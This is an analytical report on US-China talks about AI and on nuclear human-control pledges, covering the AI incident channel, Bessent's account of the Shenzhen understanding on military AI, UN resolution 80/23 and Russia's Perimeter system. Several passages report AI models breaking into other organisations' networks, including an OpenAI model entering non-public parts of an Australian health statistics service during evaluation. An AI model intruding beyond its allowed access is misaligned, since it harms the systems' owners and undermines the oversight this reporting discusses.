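The first of the four meetings took place on 30 October 2025 at an air base in Busan, South Korea, and produced a trade truce. The White House's list of results covered tariffs, rare earths, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China's account listed AI, along with money laundering and infectious diseases, among the fields where cooperation looked promising. Shortly before the meeting, Trump posted online that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but neither government reported an agreement on nuclear risk.

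The defence ministers dealt with military risk separately. A few days after Busan, Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said that he and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up channels between their armed forces to defuse problems.

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first American president to visit China since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Here the phrase describes the whole relationship, including trade, and not only nuclear forces. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. The White House presented the summit as a set of practical deals, and Beijing as a doctrine. Liu calls this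 difference "a mutually useful ambiguity".

Four days after Trump left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo described its purpose in broad terms, as promoting the technology's development and improving its governance.

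Diplomats and security officials ran the only earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. This time the work went mainly to the two countries' trade negotiators, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters. The analysis describes the trade teams' frequent meetings and fairly stable channel as an advantage, and predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The arrangement explains why Bessent, a finance minister, became the main American voice on AI talks with China, and it means that the officials leading the talks do not run a military.

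### Two texts from Washington

By the time Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September, AI had become a much more urgent subject. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) describes repeated news reports since July of advanced models breaking into other organisations' computer systems. Some of these breaches became known only months later. The AI company Anthropic had called for slower progress, and the heads of other AI companies had agreed. In response, the Trump administration criticised developers for "doomerism" and for proposing global governance.

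The two trade teams discussed AI during their talks just before the summit, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as candid and constructive. Reuters had reported in July that this would be the first AI dialogue between the two governments since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent focused on getting an incident channel, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

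The White House published its results late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list on Saturday, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
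|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

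The wording is close enough to show that officials had agreed on it beforehand. Each government changed only the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese list, published the next day, uses "AI" throughout.

The choice of name could matter. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. If a later administration returned to the usual meaning, it could argue that a mistake by an ordinary chatbot in a military headquarters was not an "SI incident", although it would still be an "AI incident" under the Chinese text. The episode also shows that an American account of what Xi accepted can differ from what his government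 then publishes, which is relevant to Bessent's later claim about Shenzhen.

AI is the seventh of eight numbered items in the Chinese list. An unnumbered paragraph at the end covers the armed forces, which agreed to finish a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible", but set no date. The list does not connect this memorandum with the AI incident channel. If faulty AI on a warship caused a dangerous encounter, the two governments would have to decide whether their AI officials or their militaries should handle the warning.

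### Which incidents would call for a warning

Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other. Bessent said a little more in a speech in New York on 10 November, describing the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what makes an incident serious or what the two sides should do after an alert.

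Two events from 2026 show why a definition would be hard to write. In June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

If the same model had entered a Chinese government network, Washington could have quickly told Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion. But first, someone at the company would have had to notice what the model had done and tell the US government, and an official there would have had to judge the incident serious enough to report. Whoever received the message in Beijing would then have had to reach the people running the affected network and persuade them that it was an accident.

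The first of these steps may be the weakest. Al-Sayed points out that governments own the missiles they notify each other about, while private companies develop the most advanced AI. American regulation is light, and companies give the government access to their models voluntarily. Some of the summer's intrusions became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore argues that copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1987, would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies. That seems too strong. A channel would miss anything a company failed to notice or preferred to hide, but it could still carry warnings that companies chose to pass on, or news of errors in a government's own systems.

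The second event began in the spring, when an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed the episode in September, a few days before Xi's visit. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the model nearly misled the United States into starting a war.

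It is unclear whether this would count as an incident under the September agreement. It involved an American model and could have led to a clash between two nuclear-armed states, and China would have wanted to know about it. But to report it, the United States would have had to admit that it had prepared to seize a Chinese ship on bad information. Since no one boarded the ship, an official could also easily decide that there was nothing to report. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow has a similar weakness, though it at least names the kinds of event it covers.

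### What should happen after an alert

An AI alert would also be harder to check than a missile notice, which the recipient can compare with what its satellites detect. If a government reports that a company's model broke into a foreign network by accident, the intrusion looks the same to the recipient as espionage would, so a government could send a false alert to disguise a deliberate attack. Technical details, such as when the model entered and which files it changed, would help the victim check the alert against its own records and repair the damage, but they might also reveal how the model works or what it can do.

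Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even this. Bessent showed such distrust when he said, in the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. An American official who believed that might not accept a Chinese message describing the next cyberattack as an accident.

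The worst case would involve AI agents getting into military networks that carry both ordinary and nuclear communications. Al-Sayed is concerned that the victim might think an enemy was trying to disable its nuclear forces. The 2022 American nuclear policy review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes summarises, Christopher LaRoche sees the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a useful example. But he says Washington and Beijing still have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common idea of how to respond, so a technical accident could look like an attack.

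Al-Sayed does see one benefit in copying the 1987 centres. They send short messages in a fixed format, and agreeing on a format would force officials to settle technical and organisational questions that a summit statement can leave open. An AI form might need fields for the time of the incident, the affected system and whether the model was still active. A company would need a way to check the model's status to complete the last field.

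### The November round and the military memorandum

Bessent said in his New York speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China did not mention either subject in its public summary of the September agreement. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes.

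Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen two days later, so either government could count that conversation as the exchange it had promised. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of talks before the end of the month. The official Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither such a round nor any progress on the incident channel.

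Work on the military memorandum is easier to follow. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November in a working group on crisis communication. Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese army's office for international cooperation. They agreed that practical measures were important and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports China's defence ministry as saying that they also discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed. Neither side's account named the memorandum.

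On 15 November the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides were trying to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit. Its sources blamed slow progress on disagreements within the American administration, according to the Russian magazine Profil's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). If that is right, it reverses the pattern of 2022 and 2023, when China cancelled meetings and refused calls while the Pentagon asked for more contact. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a signing, and it is unclear whether the two militaries have completed the text since.

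The two navies also held their annual maritime safety meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed how well each side had followed the rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air that the two defence ministries adopted in 2014, and chose topics for 2027. Because these rules already cover how captains and pilots should behave near each other, a crisis memorandum would be useful mainly if it settled which officers could call each other after an incident and how soon the other side should answer. Those were the problems after the collision near Hainan in 2001 and the balloon incident in 2023.

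### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump. On 20 November, the day after the presidents met, he told the business channel CNBC that their agreement on military AI was among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

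- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Bessent spoke as though these were the same promise, but the first is much broader. Some warships have guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Under the first version, someone would have to take part in the decision to fire, unless switching the gun on beforehand counts. The other two versions would not apply to the gun, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. They would require a human to approve a large air strike, but might allow drones to choose their own targets once the strike had begun.

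Other accounts of the meeting do not show which version Xi accepted. In the Chinese account, from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement. It does not mention weapons or the armed forces, and its summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI.

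Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The presidents probably discussed the subject much as Bessent described. He was on the trip, he had mentioned human judgment in his speech ten days before, and his account fits Xi's remark about human control and what China had accepted in Lima in 2024. It is less certain that Xi regards the conversation as a commitment. The White House had reported in September that Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept saying "AI".

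### Broader than the 2024 pledge, and weaker

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's versions all cover that decision too, because a nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition. Unlike the Lima sentence, they also cover major conventional operations, including an American strike on China's dual-use DF-26 missiles if it was large enough to count as major.

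However, the standard is lower than the one in Lima, where the presidents affirmed "human control", which suggests that a person makes the decision. Bessent said that humans must be "involved". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a few minutes because the software ranked them highly is involved, and so was the analyst whose report nearly sent American forces after a Chinese ship. That mistake would have been consistent with what Bessent described, because people used the model, read its output and prepared to act on it. The danger came from false information, and no one has claimed that Trump and Xi promised anything about that.

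The Shenzhen understanding is also less well documented than the Lima sentence, which both governments published in nearly identical words. For Shenzhen, American officials can point only to Treasury Secretary Bessent's recollection. If Chinese forces began using AI to launch attacks without human approval, Beijing could say that Xi had spoken about keeping AI under control in general and had never discussed military operations. A later American president could say that Bessent had been speaking loosely. Because the understanding has no standard wording, diplomats could not put it into the next joint statement without reopening the discussion.

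### How much the meetings are worth

Bessent argues that the meetings themselves matter. In New York he called them "historic in their frequency" and said American and Chinese leaders had never before met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China and could not get a second. Under Trump, AI has come up at each meeting, and the discussion has become more specific each time. In Busan the leaders discussed AI as a promising field for cooperation, and later meetings moved on to a dialogue, a warning channel and finally military decisions. Leaders who meet every few months can also ask each other why their officials' work is unfinished.

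Critics think the relationship depends too heavily on the two men. Magnier (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties*, reported in June that analysts saw modest results from the meetings and fewer and fewer institutional channels behind them. The military working group and the November naval talks are evidence that some of those channels still function. The AI channel illustrates the problem better because the presidents announced it two months ago and have not said which office will run it. The five specialists in Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Triumph or Procrastination?*, disagreed over whether the Washington summit was a triumph or procrastination.

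Another objection is that Trump dislikes regulation. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control during his visit in September, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent answers that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, because requiring a human to approve a major attack would not slow down an American AI company. The objection is stronger against the incident channel. Washington can warn Beijing only about accidents it knows of, and it may not learn of some unless it requires companies to report them, which is the kind of rule Trump has resisted.

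The two countries are also still competing. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States moved to tighten its controls on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test relations. China has often withheld talks to show displeasure, as it did with arms control in 2024. The AI dialogue would be easy to suspend while it has no fixed schedule or staff.

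Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the military understanding in writing there, and even one sentence would show which of Bessent's three versions Xi accepts. They will also have to deal with the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which they left unresolved in Shenzhen.

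## Attempts to extend the human-control pledge to other nuclear-armed states

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will decide on nuclear use. The United States, the United Kingdom and France did so in 2022, China in its 2024 statement with the United States, and India at the United Nations in November 2025. Russia, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise about AI, and Pakistan's position is less clear. Non-nuclear states, led by Mexico, have tried to turn these statements into a common rule. In December 2025, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control.

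### The 2022 statement and American law

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper on responsible nuclear practices to a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, which the Lima sentence does not cover. But the paper does not define which actions are critical. If software discarded most of a day's satellite images before an analyst saw any, the three governments could disagree about whether a human was sufficiently involved.

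The paper was a political declaration by three governments, and the conference never adopted it. Russia blocked the final document over references to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

Congress put part of the American promise into the defence act of December 2024, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A president can replace a nuclear policy review without Congress, but dropping this policy would take another act. The act prescribes no penalty, however, and does not bar the Pentagon from spending money on an automatic system. A bill introduced in 2023 by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal funds for launching nuclear weapons without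 meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

| State | Public position | Where, when and in what form | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint paper to the NPT conference, August 2022; nuclear policy review, October 2022; readout from Lima, November 2024 (the decision only); defence act, December 2024 | Against |
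| United Kingdom | The same, and human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint paper, August 2022 | Against |
| France | The same as in the joint paper | Joint paper, August 2022 | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Readouts from Lima, November 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | The president decides; no mention of AI | Nuclear doctrine, November 2024 | Against |
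| India | Humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons | Spoken explanation of a UN vote, November 2025 | Abstained |
| Pakistan | A body of political and military leaders controls the weapons; no clear promise about AI | National Command Authority Act, 2010 | Abstained |
| Israel | None, since it does not confirm having the weapons | None | Against |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un has sole command, but a strike follows "automatically" if an attack endangers the command system | Law on nuclear forces, September 2022 | Against |

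North Korea's law is the only one of these texts that mentions automatic use. The provision probably refers to orders that Kim has given his officers in advance, since a small country that fears losing its leader in a first strike has reason to prepare them. But the law does not specify whether a person or a machine would carry out the orders.

### Russia and Perimeter

Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which is close to a human-control pledge. The difficulty is Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders. The Soviet military put it into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know comes from retired officers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on nuclear communications. By their account it works in four steps:

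1. Leaders who fear an attack switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory, using light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff. If it does, nothing further happens.
4. If it has detected explosions and lost contact, officers in a protected bunker gain the authority to launch command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the missile forces as they fly.

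Soviet designers considered a version that needed no officers, but according to these accounts the leadership rejected it. Perimeter is therefore better described as semi-automatic, despite its popular name, "Dead Hand". Yarynich argued, plausibly, that it made war by mistake less likely, because leaders who trusted it did not have to launch on an uncertain warning. But any error in the system would come when no senior leader was available to correct it.

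The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. Neither man explained how the system works now. There is no good public evidence that Russia has removed the officers or added machine-learning software, but no foreign government could confirm that it has not.

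Russia designed Poseidon, an underwater drone with a nuclear engine, to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The United States complained that Russia had tested it while a UN committee was debating disarmament, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). If the president ordered its launch, a human would have decided to use it, but the drone might then have to steer itself for days. A human-control pledge would need to specify whether anyone must be able to call it back.

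### The summits on responsible military AI

UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that before 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly in forums outside the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea started the best known of these, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Summit | Text | On nuclear weapons | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
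| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Nothing specific | About 60 governments, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Human control and involvement in actions critical to nuclear decisions | About 60 governments, including the United States, Britain and France, but not China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | A declaration of 20 principles, mainly on human responsibility, chains of command and testing | No new pledge reported | 35 of the 85 governments present, including Britain and France, but not the United States or China |

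The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Russia has not endorsed any of the three texts, all of which are political declarations.

The nuclear wording in the Seoul text came almost directly from the three-power paper of 2022. China sent officials to Seoul but did not endorse the text, and two months later Xi accepted the narrower Lima sentence. China may have objected to the broader promise, but it could equally have objected to something else in the long document, or to the fact that its rivals had largely shaped it.

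The United States has been inconsistent too. At the Hague summit it published its own declaration on military AI, which included the nuclear promise, but the version it opened for other governments to endorse nine months later left the promise out. It endorsed the summit texts in The Hague and Seoul, then declined to endorse the one in Spain. Diplomats reuse wording from these summits, but support from the largest military powers has shrunk as the texts have become more detailed.

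### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico took the nuclear question to the General Assembly in 2025. Its original co-sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and others, including Brazil and Bolivia, joined later. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs:

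1. The Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until they have eliminated the weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report voluntarily on how they carry this out, "without prejudice to national security".
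3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution creates no legal duty, despite the word "demands". Its first paragraph is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers entire command systems, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The request to publish policies applies to "nuclear-weapon states", which usually means the five states that the NPT recognises. On that reading, it excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

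The introduction to the resolution takes note of the Lima statement. It also credits France and Britain with the broader promise of 2022, but not the United States, which made that promise in the same paper. The resolution does not explain the omission, so it is unclear whether Trump's administration stands by the broader wording.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

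### Why states with a pledge did not vote for it

France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. India abstained partly for the same reason. Its delegate said that AI might improve nuclear command and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. France and Britain had already promised human involvement in warning and analysis, so a wish to let machines launch missiles is unlikely to explain their votes.

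This objection has some merit. In November 1979, simulated attack data entered a live warning system, and software that recognised the data as a simulation might have prevented the alarm. The American, British and French militaries want tools of this kind, and the demand for human control over entire command systems could be read as restricting them. For example, a radar program discards thousands of stray signals without human review, and a rival could cite the resolution's wording to complain that such a program was not under human control.

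Russia focused more on definitions and on who should take part. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the resolution premature and said that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. He also said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions, because the subject is extremely sensitive, and that they should not separate AI from the wider question of strategic stability.

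Switzerland voted for the resolution but shared some of Russia's concern about definitions, saying the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. But Russia has not always insisted on definitions. In June 2021, January 2022 and November 2026, Putin joined other leaders in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won, each time without a definition of nuclear war. Linking AI to strategic stability would let Russia connect it to missile defence and other subjects it has long wanted to discuss, which would make a quick agreement on AI unlikely.

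Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they reveal about them. A state with a small arsenal has good reason to keep these details secret, since an enemy that knew how its launch orders travel might be able to block them. Pakistan also thought the text was too narrow, because AI creates nuclear risks outside command systems. RSIS reports that China's reasons for abstaining resembled those of the other nuclear-armed states, even though the resolution quoted China's own promise.

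RSIS suspects that the nuclear-armed states may also have wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about how states should behave. The American vote on a separate resolution supports this, at least for the United States. In 2024 the committee approved a general text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations. The United States voted for it that year but against its successor in 2025, when it warned of a global regime to impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The general resolution contained no limits on weapons and mainly set up three days of talks.

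American allies split over the nuclear resolution. Japan abstained, saying the resolution should have balanced risks and opportunities. Australia also wanted more about opportunities but voted in favour because it thought the resolution would show that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear policy.

### The sponsors' answer

Mexico, which had consulted other governments since July, stressed through its delegate that the resolution would place little burden on anyone, since it created no new body and needed no money. Egypt's delegate complained that the sponsors had already given up much of what they originally wanted in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which refused to support it anyway.

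The sponsors can best answer the objection about definitions by pointing to the resolution's third paragraph, which calls for talks to develop common understandings. Governments would never start discussing human control if they had to agree on its meaning first. The resolution also partly addresses the concern about secrecy by making reports voluntary and exempting matters of national security.

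The choice of forum is harder to settle. Zimbabwe's delegate argued that nuclear-armed states should answer to the international community through the NPT's review conferences. Countries without nuclear weapons would suffer from fallout and economic collapse after a nuclear war, so they have a fair claim to be heard. But they cannot supply the technical knowledge of command systems that a detailed rule would require, and only the nuclear-armed states could carry one out. The UN could set a general expectation, and a smaller group could decide what it means for a warning centre.

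Some of the resolution's sponsors also feared that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would make the weapons look more acceptable. The resolution states that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament, and Zimbabwe added that its vote did not permit any use of nuclear weapons.

### The NPT conference of 2026

Mexico and its supporters had another chance at the NPT review conference, which met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) compares the conference's successive drafts. Proposals to require human control of nuclear command had unusually broad support at first. Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, backed versions of them. Cambodia said that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

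Russia called the reference unnecessary, and later drafts left it out. According to InDepthNews (2026), Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. The General Assembly decided by majority vote, but the conference works by consensus, so one state's determined objection can be enough to remove a paragraph.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The evidence is stronger for Russia than for the other four nuclear-armed members, the United States, Britain, France and China. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, but that does not show that the other four wanted the AI wording removed. They may simply have found it convenient that Russia objected first.

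The conference failed for reasons other than AI. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight in search of agreement, then chose not to submit it for a decision. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran rejected, and this dispute was an important obstacle. Even if the two countries had settled it, the final document would have contained no promise about human control. This was the third review conference in a row without an agreed outcome, and the next is due in 2031.

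### Later in 2026

Three days of talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026 dealt mostly with conventional weapons, but many participants said that humans must make nuclear decisions, according to Arms Control Today (2026). Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary measures, but did not have to choose among them.

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition had weakened the text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding. Resistance to binding rules on AI therefore extends beyond nuclear command.

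In November 2026 another UN General Assembly committee approved Russia's own resolution on governing AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. Kommersant reports that the sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea, had excluded military uses from the resolution.

On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. They warned that AI in command and early warning could raise the risk of nuclear use. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

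## Proposals for talks on military AI, and how each would work

Researchers in the United States, China and Europe have drafted proposals that are narrower than the UN resolution and that a few nuclear-armed states could adopt among themselves. Governments would define what human control means, agree on rules for uncrewed ships, warn each other about accidents and not interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. None of these proposals would limit how much AI a military may have.

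Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that such measures should be judged as confidence-building measures. The channel and dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September have no verification or enforcement, and would not change which country leads in AI. Some Americans want more, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who has called for agreements that would constrain AI development somewhat in both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that his approach treats the talks as an arms control negotiation, and argues that even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious for the next phase.

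### The case for starting with nuclear weapons

In November 2026 Perry World House argued that governments might agree more easily on AI in the nuclear field than on other AI or nuclear issues. Nuclear arms control has stalled, but worry about AI is pushing governments to talk, so nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on that interest. The institute has started a project to find measures that Beijing, different leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept.

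It acknowledges that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new, and that private companies are heavily involved in this one. But it also argues that the companies' role could help, because their standards and testing methods are partly public and negotiators could refer to them without describing a classified programme.

The Lima sentence of 2024 supports the argument, because China accepted it while refusing to discuss its nuclear forces. But in 2025 none of the nuclear-armed states voted for broader wording at the UN, so agreement may be easy only on the final decision to launch.

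Some Chinese specialists would start elsewhere. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers nuclear weapons so sensitive that China and the United States should build on principles they already share and look for deeper cooperation outside the military. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the university's international security centre, recommends beginning with the misuse of AI by non-state groups. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, take a view closer to Perry World House's. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), they call military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two countries, because both want to avoid unintended escalation.

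### A shared statement on human control

Sun's main nuclear proposal, from June 2026, is for China and the United States to encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle in the Lima sentence. That would commit all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also proposes seeking this commitment from the other nuclear-armed states, and suggests that the UN Security Council could endorse it.

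Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also wants governments to agree on definitions. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), two governments without a shared definition of "meaningful human control" could use the phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published their proposals together in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed them a week later.

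Agreeing on definitions would take work. Su and colleagues report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical command systems. The American term also includes facilities, procedures and people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and largely avoids the word "control". In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has objected to any discussion of how much human involvement is enough.

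In nuclear operations, a human in the loop has historically meant someone who checks the information from the command system, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons lists what operators should be able to do, such as limit the targets, change the mission and switch the weapon off. A nuclear definition could draw on both. For example, it might require that an officer see the satellite and radar readings separately before software combines them, and have the authority to reject the combined result. This would preserve the kind of check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

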